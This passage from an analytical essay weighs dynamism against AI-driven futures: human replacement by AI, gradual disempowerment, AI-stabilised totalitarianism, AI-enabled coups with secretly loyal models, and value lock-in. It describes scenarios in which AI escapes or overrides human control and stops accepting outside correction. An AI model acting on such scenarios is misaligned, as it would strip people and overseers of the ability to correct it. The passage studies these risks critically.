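Toner admits that Postrel never writes directly about whether dynamism requires human agency. Toner infers this requirement by analogy, arguing that Postrel would surely not celebrate a world where wealthy corporations created and competed while most people could not take part. Without the requirement, Toner thinks, dynamism leads naturally to effective accelerationism (e/acc) and to what Bostrom called a "Disneyland with no children".

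In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines competition favouring minds that work efficiently without being conscious, until society has immense wealth and advanced technology but no conscious beings to enjoy them. Verdon has replied that such "zombie" intelligences are no cause for worry, because evolution will put them at a disadvantage. He may be right, but nobody knows what consciousness contributes to a mind, or whether a mind could do the same work more efficiently without it.

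Postrel also wrote about Disneyland, where Disney kept rebuilding Tomorrowland because visitors could find it dull and stay away. A park with no visitors could still open a new ride every year, but nobody would be there to find the rides dull.

Her definition of dynamism as evolution through variation, feedback and adaptation is too broad on its own. Hospital bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic fit it, because they vary, the antibiotic kills most of them, and the survivors multiply. But hardly anyone would call them a dynamist society, because they have no purposes and so cannot make mistakes by their own standards. Under Premise 1, open-ended progress is valuable because people can correct their mistakes, so there must be somebody for whom things can go wrong. Some condition about agency therefore follows from dynamism.

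This does not mean the agents have to be human. AI systems with their own aims that could criticise one another and leave bad arrangements would seem to qualify. Toner partly concedes this when she mentions "post-human" agency and calls it a can of worms. Her comparison with corporations also depends more on most people being able to take part than on the word "human". Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley want to become posthuman themselves, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers. If a few rich people did that and ran everything, the world would still have human agency of a sort, but few dynamists would want that world.

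A dynamist who drops the human part of the condition still has good objections to replacement, including the lack of consent. People alive now have homes, children, contracts and plans, and the enduring commitments that Postrel's rules allow are worth little if a stronger party can cancel them all. If change had to be voluntary, as Sutton wishes, nearly every route to extinction would be ruled out, because billions of people would have to agree.

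Another objection is that the decision would be irreversible. People would be betting that the successors were conscious, had aims worth having and would stay able to correct themselves. If they were wrong about any of this, the people who might have noticed would be gone. Keeping humans around as well would take very little of a large AI civilisation's resources and would preserve at least one independent source of criticism.

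The successors might also be less varied than they seem. Sutton and Patel discussed an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn different things and then absorbs what they learn. The copies would run many trials, but a single mind would judge them all, so Hayek's objection to central planners would apply. Sutton worries that anything this mind absorbed could carry hidden goals and change or destroy it. An AI that feared this might well stop listening to outsiders.

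### Who would accept replacement

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attacks people who would accept AI replacing humanity. He quotes Sutton as saying that human extinction would be OK if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. But he worries less about accelerationists than about total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing and don't mind which beings have it. If AIs could enjoy far more pleasure per watt than people, total utilitarians would have reason to give them nearly everything. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that considers a compromise in which such AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans the rest.

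Bostrom uses the image of an empty Disneyland to warn about a world with nobody conscious in it. Someone worried only about that outcome could still accept human extinction if the surviving machines were happy.

Hendrycks says that such people could be dangerous without wanting anyone to die. If the public voted to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge, a utilitarian at an AI company might see the vote as a harmful "lock-in" of human control and release a system able to overturn it. Hendrycks repeats estimates by one researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because it would be fitter to survive. Some of Hendrycks's other evidence is about who married or shared a house with whom, which is weak evidence of what they would do. Utilitarians also have a strong reason to fear badly aligned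 AI, since it might fill the universe with something that nobody enjoys.

Hendrycks's alternative is Eigenism, which weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. That would give people a reason to prefer a human future without denying that AIs matter, but it is not a dynamist reason. A dynamist would find his practical suggestion harder to accept. He writes that once AI research needs fewer people, it may make sense for the US government to block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies. Officials would then decide which moral views may shape the technology, and the same agency could later act against views that Hendrycks shares.

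In October 2026 Elon Musk described humanity as a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. He said humanity would succeed by spreading superintelligence to the stars. Many people took this to mean that AI should replace our species, according to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026). Others are merely resigned to AI taking control. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a big AI lab who expected an AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this, but he saw no other option and feared extinction more. In that future people might live very comfortably, but if the AI made a mistake they could only hope that it noticed.

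### How people could lose control without a takeover

Many accounts of AI catastrophe involve a system that seizes power, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route that doesn't require one, which they call gradual disempowerment.

The paper starts from the present, when institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and customs and religions need people to practise them and pass them on. This gives ordinary people influence beyond their votes, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse an order. David Duvenaud, one of its authors, told Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them. He thinks competition between countries spread democracy, because those that schooled ordinary people and gave them a say in government became richer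 and stronger in war.

Humans could lose influence without anyone intending it, as AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human work and judgment, and eventually for human artists and companions. A company that keeps people in jobs that machines do better will lose business to one that replaces them. Managers who insist on checking every decision will be slower than rivals who let the AI decide.

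As the need for people falls, so does their hold on each part of society:

- In the economy, wages shrink and people make fewer of the decisions about what to produce. More of the output can go to other machines and companies.
- In culture, AI systems produce much of what people read, watch and believe. In the past, an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. Once machines can spread ideas and keep the economy running, even a very harmful idea could thrive.
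- In the state, tax comes from AI companies instead of wages, and machines do more of the administration and policing. Governments that live on oil money already depend less on their citizens' consent.

These losses reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need many workers can spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules. A government that does not depend on its citizens has less reason to protect their savings. People are less likely to object if their culture treats handing over decisions to AI as progress. Voters who lost their wages would normally turn to the state for help, but by then the state might also need them less and so have less reason to help.

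Companies run entirely by AI could come to hold most capital even if no other company ever handed its decisions to AI. Suppose, for illustration, that companies with a tenth of all capital let AI make every decision and grow by 10% a year, while the rest keep people in charge and grow by 5%. The fully automated companies would hold half of all capital after about 47 years and 92% after a century.

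Premise 2 lists only extinction, stable totalitarianism and value lock-in, so gradual disempowerment would be an addition. It is also the most awkward case for dynamists. They usually rely on competition to punish institutions that fail people, but here competition rewards companies that do without people, so freer markets could speed up disempowerment. Postrel's account of learning covers more than markets, though. It depends on customers who can go elsewhere and critics who can make institutions face consequences for failure, and both have less influence when people have little money and nobody needs their work.

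### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Prague philosopher Jedlička (2026) finds Kulveit and colleagues' account too mechanical. The many feedback loops they describe all make matters worse. Jedlička argues that people notice what is happening to them, disagree about what it means and organise. They may resist simply because they feel pushed, and countries may adopt AI at very different speeds. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people must still decide to go through.

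His objection relies on the kind of criticism and response that dynamists count on. It is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but it does not show that the resistance would work. Strikes and mutinies have force because employers need workers and armies need soldiers. If those needs have already gone, angry people have much less to bargain with, so they would have to act fairly early. Jedlička does not promise a good outcome either. He thinks the worst disruption may come from conflict over AI that people expect but do not yet have, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

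In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of humans. People will stop earning wages, but some will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AIs earn anything, competition may push their pay down to subsistence, and governments can tax it. Humans with money will also decide which culture sells. In the calculation above, the automated companies would still have human shareholders, and Davidson would ask what those shareholders had lost.

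Kulveit replied that people can own something without controlling it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, but the monarch, who once had a good deal of say over it, now has almost none. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but a person who lives entirely on dividends would have nothing to fall back on. Kulveit also argued that culture shapes what consumers want, so their demand is a weak check on it.

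The King's example also supports Davidson, because English kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his, and Parliament had him beheaded. Davidson doubts that the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would drift into powerlessness while truthful AI advisers were warning them. He guesses that if researchers solve the technical side of alignment, such a drift is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Kulveit thinks it is wrong to assume that a few dozen people are in control to begin with, because those nominally in charge of a state or a large company often serve it more than they direct it. An AI aligned to the institution might gradually reduce their role to formal approval.

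They also disagree about whether losing control would be bad. Davidson thinks a well-aligned AI might make much better decisions than people do, and he compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old. A dynamist could accept some of this, since people already let experts decide many things for them. But patients can change doctors, and children grow up and make their own decisions. Handing decisions to an AI would be delegation only if people could still dismiss it and had some way to tell when they should. Otherwise, they would be relying on it never to need correcting.

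Davidson adds that people would have time to respond to a gradual problem, and AI to help them. That is probably true of falling wages, which people would notice quickly. It is less true of a change in what people want, since they might not see it as a problem. Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms selling AI that flatters its users and plays down the long-term risks. In this scenario, some people still want truthful AI and can buy it, but others take their warnings as an attack. Cautious people become a shrinking minority because they start fewer companies and use less AI.

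Davidson still thinks it much more likely that a small group of people would keep power while everyone else lost it. For most people the difference would be small, because they could no longer correct anything themselves. But it would matter a great deal that those few people could still notice and reverse a mistake if they wanted to.

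## Totalitarian rule made stable by AI

If a small group kept power while everyone else lost it, the effect on the future would depend on how long the group could hold on. Under Premise 2, stable totalitarianism would permanently end the correction of mistakes, but no totalitarian regime has come close to lasting forever. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and the Soviet Union about seventy. An argument that AI would change this has to start with what brought such regimes down.

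### Why past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the collapse of totalitarian regimes in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He defines a totalitarian regime as one with an official ideology that covers all of life, a single party under a leader, police terror, and party control of the media, the army and the economy. He notes that ordinary dictatorships, which demand less, have been much more durable.

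Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany, but Caplan thinks Hitler would have stayed in power for life with a less aggressive foreign policy, since he faced no serious opposition at home and his own generals wanted more caution. Stalin and Mao were less expansionist and ruled until they died. Their successors softened both systems. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect put Chinese farming back in private hands, and Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control.

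Caplan argues that these systems fell because their new leaders were no longer willing to accept the loss of lives and wealth. He rejects the explanation that they fell because they did not work, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. Many officials had lost faith because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier, and the most senior officials were the most likely to have seen this for themselves. A regime could keep its future leaders from making this comparison by closing the border, but then it could not borrow foreign ideas and would gradually fall behind countries that might one day overthrow it.

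New technology has also changed what people believe and whom they obey. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the examples of farming, which brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread.

Most dictators have more to fear from their colleagues than from crowds or foreign armies. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who had lost power by unconstitutional means since the Second World War. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, popular uprisings removed 32, and foreign intervention removed 16.

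Caplan regards succession as the main weakness of totalitarian regimes, and he thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them fit forever. Yet an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, suggests that the average dictator would last only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because the average dictator is much less secure than Stalin was and usually loses power to a rival before aging can end his rule.

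The effect of removing one cause of collapse also depends on which others remain. Suppose that each year a dictator has an 8% chance of being overthrown by rivals and a 2% chance of dying. The average reign is ten years. Without death it would be twelve and a half years, and without overthrows it would be fifty. If neither could happen, the reign would never end. A technology that removes only one cause may therefore add very little to the length of a reign, so it matters whether AI could remove all of them.

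### Caplan's estimate

Caplan, writing before modern AI, worried about brain scans that could expose doubters inside the party, drugs or genetic screening that could make people docile, and treatments that could keep a leader alive. He did not expect better surveillance to make regimes last longer. After Stalin's death, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the whole Soviet Union afraid, and watching the public does little to reveal a reformer like Gorbachev inside the party.

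He put the chance at 5% that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He also said how the figure would change under certain conditions:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
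| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures are not quite consistent. Caplan writes that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than an even chance, the last row alone would put the overall probability above 12.5%, not at 5%. He admits that the exercise involves guesswork, and his numbers are more useful as a guide to what he thinks matters. His figures make a world with one government 250 times as dangerous as a world with at least as many countries as today. The 5% is not an estimate of the risk from AI or of the risk this century.

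### How AGI could remove each cause

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. The goals could be benign, such as keeping future decisions democratic, but the same methods would work for a tyrant.

The institution would first have to preserve its goals. The writers of the Bible left a text, but nobody can ask them about a new technology. AGI could preserve goals better than a text can, because it would let an institution store whole minds. An AI could spend years questioning a regime's founders about difficult cases, and later rulers could consult it about situations the founders never imagined. If scientists learn to copy human brains into computers, the regime might even be able to store copies of the founders' own minds.

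Computers can keep such a mind intact by holding several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of becoming corrupt before the next check. With three copies, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 1 in 3,400. With nine copies, it is about 1 in 80 million. This works only if the errors are independent, but a meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside it. The institution would keep copies all over the world, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

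The regime must then carry out its goals. Past regimes had to rely on officials, soldiers and engineers who had wishes of their own. AGI could do all of that work if people knew how to align it. Nobody does yet, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that a regime would need to solve only a fairly easy version of the problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and its goals would not have to match the rulers' wishes exactly. The regime could ban competing systems, so its own AI would not have to be the fastest or cheapest, and its engineers could take as long as they liked to inspect it. If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to take over, which would also be bad for dynamists.

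An AI that starts out loyal might still change as it learns. The institution could reduce this drift by frequently resetting its AI systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind and brief each one differently. Answers that depended on the order of the facts would be a warning sign. The copies could then discuss the case and vote. Copies with less exposure to possible causes of drift would supervise the systems that needed long experience to do their jobs. The supervisors could also test these systems in realistic simulations and examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

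A sufficiently cautious institution could forbid anyone to study questions that might still divide the copies or weaken their loyalty. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology, so that the founders' instructions never had to cover anything new.

Finally, the institution would have to survive attacks and disasters. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it begins with uncontested military and economic dominance. They cite an estimate that there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of natural disasters destroying humanity or permanently collapsing civilisation this century. The main global threat from asteroids and volcanoes is dust that blocks the sun. Machines that ran on nuclear power or stored energy could last until the dust cleared.

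To guard against rebels, the institution could in principle assign an AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced AI chips, which together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person would have cost nearly $88,000 a year. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. If it fell a hundredfold, watching everyone would cost about $7 trillion a year, less than a tenth of what the world economy now produces. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. It might be enough to stop people from building very destructive weapons or a rival power, and from escaping into space to start again.

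The table shows how these steps correspond to the ways in which regimes have fallen.

| Cause of collapse | What would remove it | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign defeat or foreign example | A single institution that governs the whole world | Uncontested dominance |
| Death and succession | Copied minds that preserve the original goals | AGI |
| Technology that favours new values | A lead too large for any invention to overcome, or an end to invention | Uncontested dominance |
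| Defection by soldiers and officials | AI staff that share the regime's goals, with resets and votes to limit drift | Solved alignment |
| Popular revolt | Loyal AI systems that far outnumber the population | Solved alignment and uncontested dominance |

### Possible is not the same as likely

Finnveden and colleagues regard the arguments about preserving information and surviving attacks as solid, and are less sure about alignment and drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to prevent, but they can't show that they have identified every possible source of drift.

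They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because a regime that accepted complete stagnation could last that long. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if no alien civilisation interferes, and they would put the chance that this is feasible at 20% at the very least.

Finnveden and colleagues repeatedly say that all of these judgments concern what people could do with AGI, not how likely anyone is to do it. Their claim about defending the institution assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up, and a dictator who controls one country is far from having that support.

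They do offer some tentative reasons to expect attempts at lasting rule. Some authoritarian leaders have wanted lasting influence, and AGI might speed up wars and shifts of power so much that rulers would need far more stability just to live out their lives in safety. A regime could make itself secure for a few decades, use that time to improve its methods, and then secure the next few centuries, without having planned from the start to last a million years. That gradual route is more plausible than a world conference that founds a permanent tyranny. It would also be harder to oppose, because there might never be a decision that was obviously the last chance to object.

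### Facial recognition in China

Existing AI is well short of what Finnveden and colleagues describe, but governments already use it to control people. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese authorities prevent unrest. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats (of a boycott, for example) between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with government purchasing records, including about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make facial recognition AI. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

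When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, rose by one standard deviation, the agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the police buy the most AI where they already expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather. Rain, thunder and wind affect whether people protest on a given day, and the police can't control them. If AI suppresses protest, weather that usually encourages unrest should have less effect where the police already own a lot of AI.

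In the study, one standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of weather on unrest by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not either, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects richer or better-run prefectures.

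The estimated effect of AI alone is not very precise, and in two of the four versions of the analysis it is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. News reports from a censored country are also an imperfect record of unrest, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

Even if the estimates are correct, fewer protests may not make a regime last longer. Uprisings removed only about a tenth of the leaders in Svolik's count, and facial recognition would not have warned the Soviet Politburo that Gorbachev was a threat to the regime. Beraja and colleagues have shown that AI can weaken one threat to a dictatorship, though probably not the most dangerous one. They do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

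### Ruling without willing soldiers

AI that could replace soldiers and officials would matter more, because rulers now depend on people to carry out their orders. A ruler who orders an army to fire on a crowd needs enough soldiers to obey, and so does a general who plans a coup.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote in January 2026 that such AI could be only one or two years away, but could also take considerably longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he identified four tools autocrats could use against their own citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda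 tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice from AI.

These tools address most of the weaknesses of earlier regimes. Autonomous weapons do not refuse orders, and surveillance could uncover protests as well as plots among officials. Years of propaganda tailored to each person might prevent the loss of faith that Caplan considers decisive. A good AI strategist might have advised Hitler not to declare war on the United States. Amodei thinks these dangers are worth preparing for, but he writes that nothing in his essay is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood.

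Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". A post called *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that he cites the danger from China as a reason to help the US government develop new weapons, even though he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their own government's AI. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. He also explains that humans have kept some balance of power because each person can be in only one place at a time, needs the unreliable cooperation of others, and eventually dies, limits that copies of an AI model do not share.

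An established democracy could therefore be at risk too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group might seize power. A head of government could deploy AI soldiers and officials that obey one person instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that other people later put in charge of weapons. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan and carry out a coup. The suggested precautions include training military AI to refuse illegal orders, searching models for hidden loyalties, and ensuring that no single group has sole access to the best systems. Dynamists should find these measures easier to support than most, because they put more people in a position to object.

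### What would happen to invention and correction

A regime of this kind would end dissent, and if it ruled the whole world, nobody could leave. Whether it would also end invention is less clear.

Beraja and colleagues also followed facial recognition companies that won a first contract with a public security agency in a prefecture that had recently had a lot of unrest. Two years later, these firms had produced around ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of about 49%. Some of the products were for commercial customers. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, and there was no sign that other AI companies suffered. One likely reason for these gains is that police contracts give firms access to huge amounts of data, which they can use to develop other products.

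Repression and innovation can therefore support each other, at least for a while. Beraja and colleagues compare the firms in China with Soviet aerospace and the chemical industry of imperial Germany. They acknowledge that most of the new software consisted of small improvements, and that autocrats can still discourage inventors by threatening to take their property. But a dynamist can't assume that a repressive government will fall behind.

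Unlike China, a world government would have no foreign competitors. Caplan points out that it could therefore stagnate without falling behind anyone. It might even prefer to stagnate, since a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against dangerous change. Invention would help the regime most while it was still trying to become dominant, and might threaten it afterward.

AI's effect on a totalitarian regime's ability to correct its mistakes is harder to judge. Caplan argues that totalitarian governments miss disasters because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Mao's Great Leap Forward starved about 30 million people. AI officials would have no families to protect or careers to lose, so they could report a failing harvest before anyone starved, if the rulers wanted the truth. A regime run by AI might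 therefore correct some kinds of mistake much better than the Soviet Union did.

The regime would correct its mistakes only by its own standards, though. Suppose the government forces a religious minority out of its villages. AI advisers might warn that this will reduce food production, and the government might respond by moving the people more efficiently. The villagers think the mistake is moving them at all, but they have no way to influence the decision. Under premise 1, a regime like this would destroy most of what makes progress valuable, even if its engineers kept inventing things.

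Caplan also considers a version in which drugs or genetic engineering make people want whatever their government asks of them. This would involve much less violence, but it might also leave nobody able to see that anything was wrong.

### How such a regime might still fall

Large organisations tend to decay as staff look after their own interests, rules accumulate, and managers hear what they want to hear. Finnveden and colleagues reply, fairly convincingly, that many of these problems arise from employing people whose goals differ from the organisation's. A regime with loyal AI staff that it could reset would not have that problem. Without competitors, it could also survive being very inefficient.

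Their reply is weaker against faults that all the copies share. A vote among copies removes random errors, but copies with the same blind spot will all vote the same way. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they are unsure about computer security, since a single attack might do worldwide damage to a very centralised system when a more varied one would survive. The collapse of such a regime would not necessarily free anyone, and many people might die if the same AI systems ran the farms and power stations.

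AI could also make dictatorships less stable in the short run, because the rulers might turn on one another. The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* is strongest once somebody has chosen the goals and given them to loyal AI, but the struggle over that choice could be fierce. A leader with an obedient AI army would no longer need the generals or the party. Generals and party officials would know this, so they would have good reason to act before the AI army was ready.

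Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rulers who distrust each other could agree on a compromise, build AI systems to represent it, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. None of the rulers could then break the agreement. This would work only if they all trusted the people who trained the AI, and they have a reason not to, because those people could give it secret loyalties. If it did work, it would protect the rulers from one another but leave everyone else with even less chance of a successor who relaxes the regime, as Khrushchev did after Stalin.

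The most important objection is that no country may ever become dominant enough. Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a breakthrough in a field such as AI might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan answers that modern communications make it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also describes such outcomes as not particularly likely, because a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems as well as resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world.

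Rival states protect people from lasting totalitarian rule only if some of them are freer. Caplan takes seriously the possibility of a world like that of George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian states fight one another forever. Officials in each state would see the same poverty abroad as at home, so they would have no reason to lose faith in their own system.

AI could also make it easier for a regime to survive alongside free countries. A country that closed its borders used to fall behind because it had to do without foreign ideas. If AI researchers could supply enough new ideas at home, a government could keep its officials away from foreign influence and still match its rivals' economies and weapons. Free countries would still prevent the regime from ruling the world and give anyone who escaped somewhere to go. But free countries might no longer produce the kind of doubts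 among the regime's leaders that helped to end Soviet rule.

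## Permanent lock-in of values

A totalitarian regime would fix its values by force, but values might also stop changing in a society where governments change and people don't fear the police. Premise 2 lists value lock-in as a separate way for the correction of mistakes to end. Whether it belongs there depends on how the term is defined, and writers on the subject define it differently.

### When values count as locked in

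In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) classifies existential catastrophes by the kind of future humanity gets stuck with: a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation in a terrible form with little or no value. He calls the key features of such a future "almost impossible to change". His test is whether anyone is still able to change them.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by how far the range of likely outcomes has shrunk. Global value lock-in happens at a particular time if, before then, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. After that time, all powerful actors must hold values from a much smaller set, and it must be very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The standard for "unlikely" is the judgement of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations. People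 living through the change might see things quite differently. The lock-in can eventually end, but it must last at least millions of years.

Suppose a tyrant imposes a creed and loyal AI police enforce it. His subjects can't change it, and he could repeal it tomorrow but never will. Under Ord's test, whether the creed is locked in depends on whether the tyrant counts as someone able to change it. Finnveden and colleagues avoid Ord's definition for this reason, and the difficulty gets worse with AI systems built to dislike certain changes. On their own definition, the creed is clearly locked in whatever the subjects privately believe, because only the values of powerful actors matter.

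Suppose that a society has debated its values for centuries. Anyone may still challenge them, and a good enough argument would still change them, but new arguments have become rare and a change of mind is very unlikely. This is not lock-in by Ord's test, but it probably is by the other definition, if the society could once have ended up with quite different values. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition treats one person's rash decision to fix today's opinions the same as the settled view of people who have thought hard and remain open to changing their minds.

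| | Almost impossible to change? (Ord) | Far fewer values likely? (Finnveden and colleagues) | Who can correct a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A creed that nobody can repeal | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| A creed that a tyrant could repeal but never will | Depends on whether the tyrant counts | Yes | Only the tyrant |
| A society that has reflected for centuries | No | Probably | Anyone with a good argument |

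A dynamist who accepts premise 1 should regret both versions of the creed but not the reflective society. Under that premise, the loss depends on whether the prevailing values could be corrected if they turned out to be wrong. The error would persist under the tyrant, whereas in the reflective society someone could point it out and others would listen. Hardly anyone expects arithmetic to change either, and few people regret that. A dynamist who values having many possible outcomes for its own sake would have some regrets about the reflective society, but would then also have to regret a secure ban on slavery.

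People whose values haven't changed for three hundred years may have excellent reasons for keeping them, or they may have stopped listening to objections. It may be hard for them to tell which. Better evidence than the stability of their values would be whether they still change their minds about smaller things, and whether dissenters can live by other values and show how that turns out.

### How values could settle without a tyrant

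In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that actions taken today can have lasting effects on the distant future, even apart from causing or preventing extinction. Many people who think about the distant future assume that such effects will eventually fade. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in" because early events can largely determine a society's course even if the society keeps changing. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligence, which country it was could still matter in the far future, even if its system of government later changed a great deal.

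Some of MacAskill's lock-in mechanisms give people more control over what comes after them. AI-run institutions that could preserve a tyrant's creed could also uphold a constitution. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. The constitution might be a liberal one, and voters might gladly approve it.

Very long lives would also tend to lock in values, even if nobody planned it. According to a saying loosely based on a remark by the physicist Max Planck, science advances one funeral at a time. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If the people who run governments, companies and churches stopped dying, their views would keep the influence that now passes to younger people.

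New generations might not bring new views. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's. If parents had had this power in 1900, many would have given their children the usual opinions of the time about race and women. They would have thought this was kind, and no central authority would have had to tell them to do it.

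People could also modify themselves. A believer might remove their own capacity to doubt, and MacAskill thinks social pressure could lead ordinary people to make themselves incapable of holding views their neighbours abhor. Some preferences would then be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a particular teacher and to keep wanting to obey.

MacAskill's other mechanisms remove things that used to upset long-term plans. With little left to invent and no rival powers, even a mild world government would face less pressure to change than countries do now. Settling space could make ownership permanent, because if a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets there first can keep it. Allocating star systems first come, first served would favour the strongest groups at the time, and auctioning them would favour the richest. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the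 Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way. But *Better Futures*, Forethought's collected edition of his essays, says in a note that secure borders would not amount to lock-in by themselves, because ideas could still cross them.

Several of these changes together might settle the world's values by default. Finnveden and colleagues call one such combination "not very unlikely": finished technology, people who don't age, AI that anyone can easily align to any goal, and AI that is equally good at gaining power whatever its final goals.

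Lock-in might also happen fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If the last hundred years had passed ten times as fast, they write, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They point out that slow trial and error would not keep up. This should trouble dynamists more than any single mechanism of lock-in, because people would have to make decisions about designed minds or property in space before they had seen the results of earlier ones. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three.

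The obvious objection to permanent lock-in is that values have never stopped changing for long. MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* compares society to molten glass that may cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious that society is still malleable, that people can shape its future values, and that early flexibility tends to give way to rigidity. MacAskill replies in a later essay that a roulette ball is also wildly unpredictable until it drops into a slot. But the ball drops because friction slows the wheel. The comparison supports lock-in only if the causes of value change also run out, so the argument depends on the mechanisms that would stop them.

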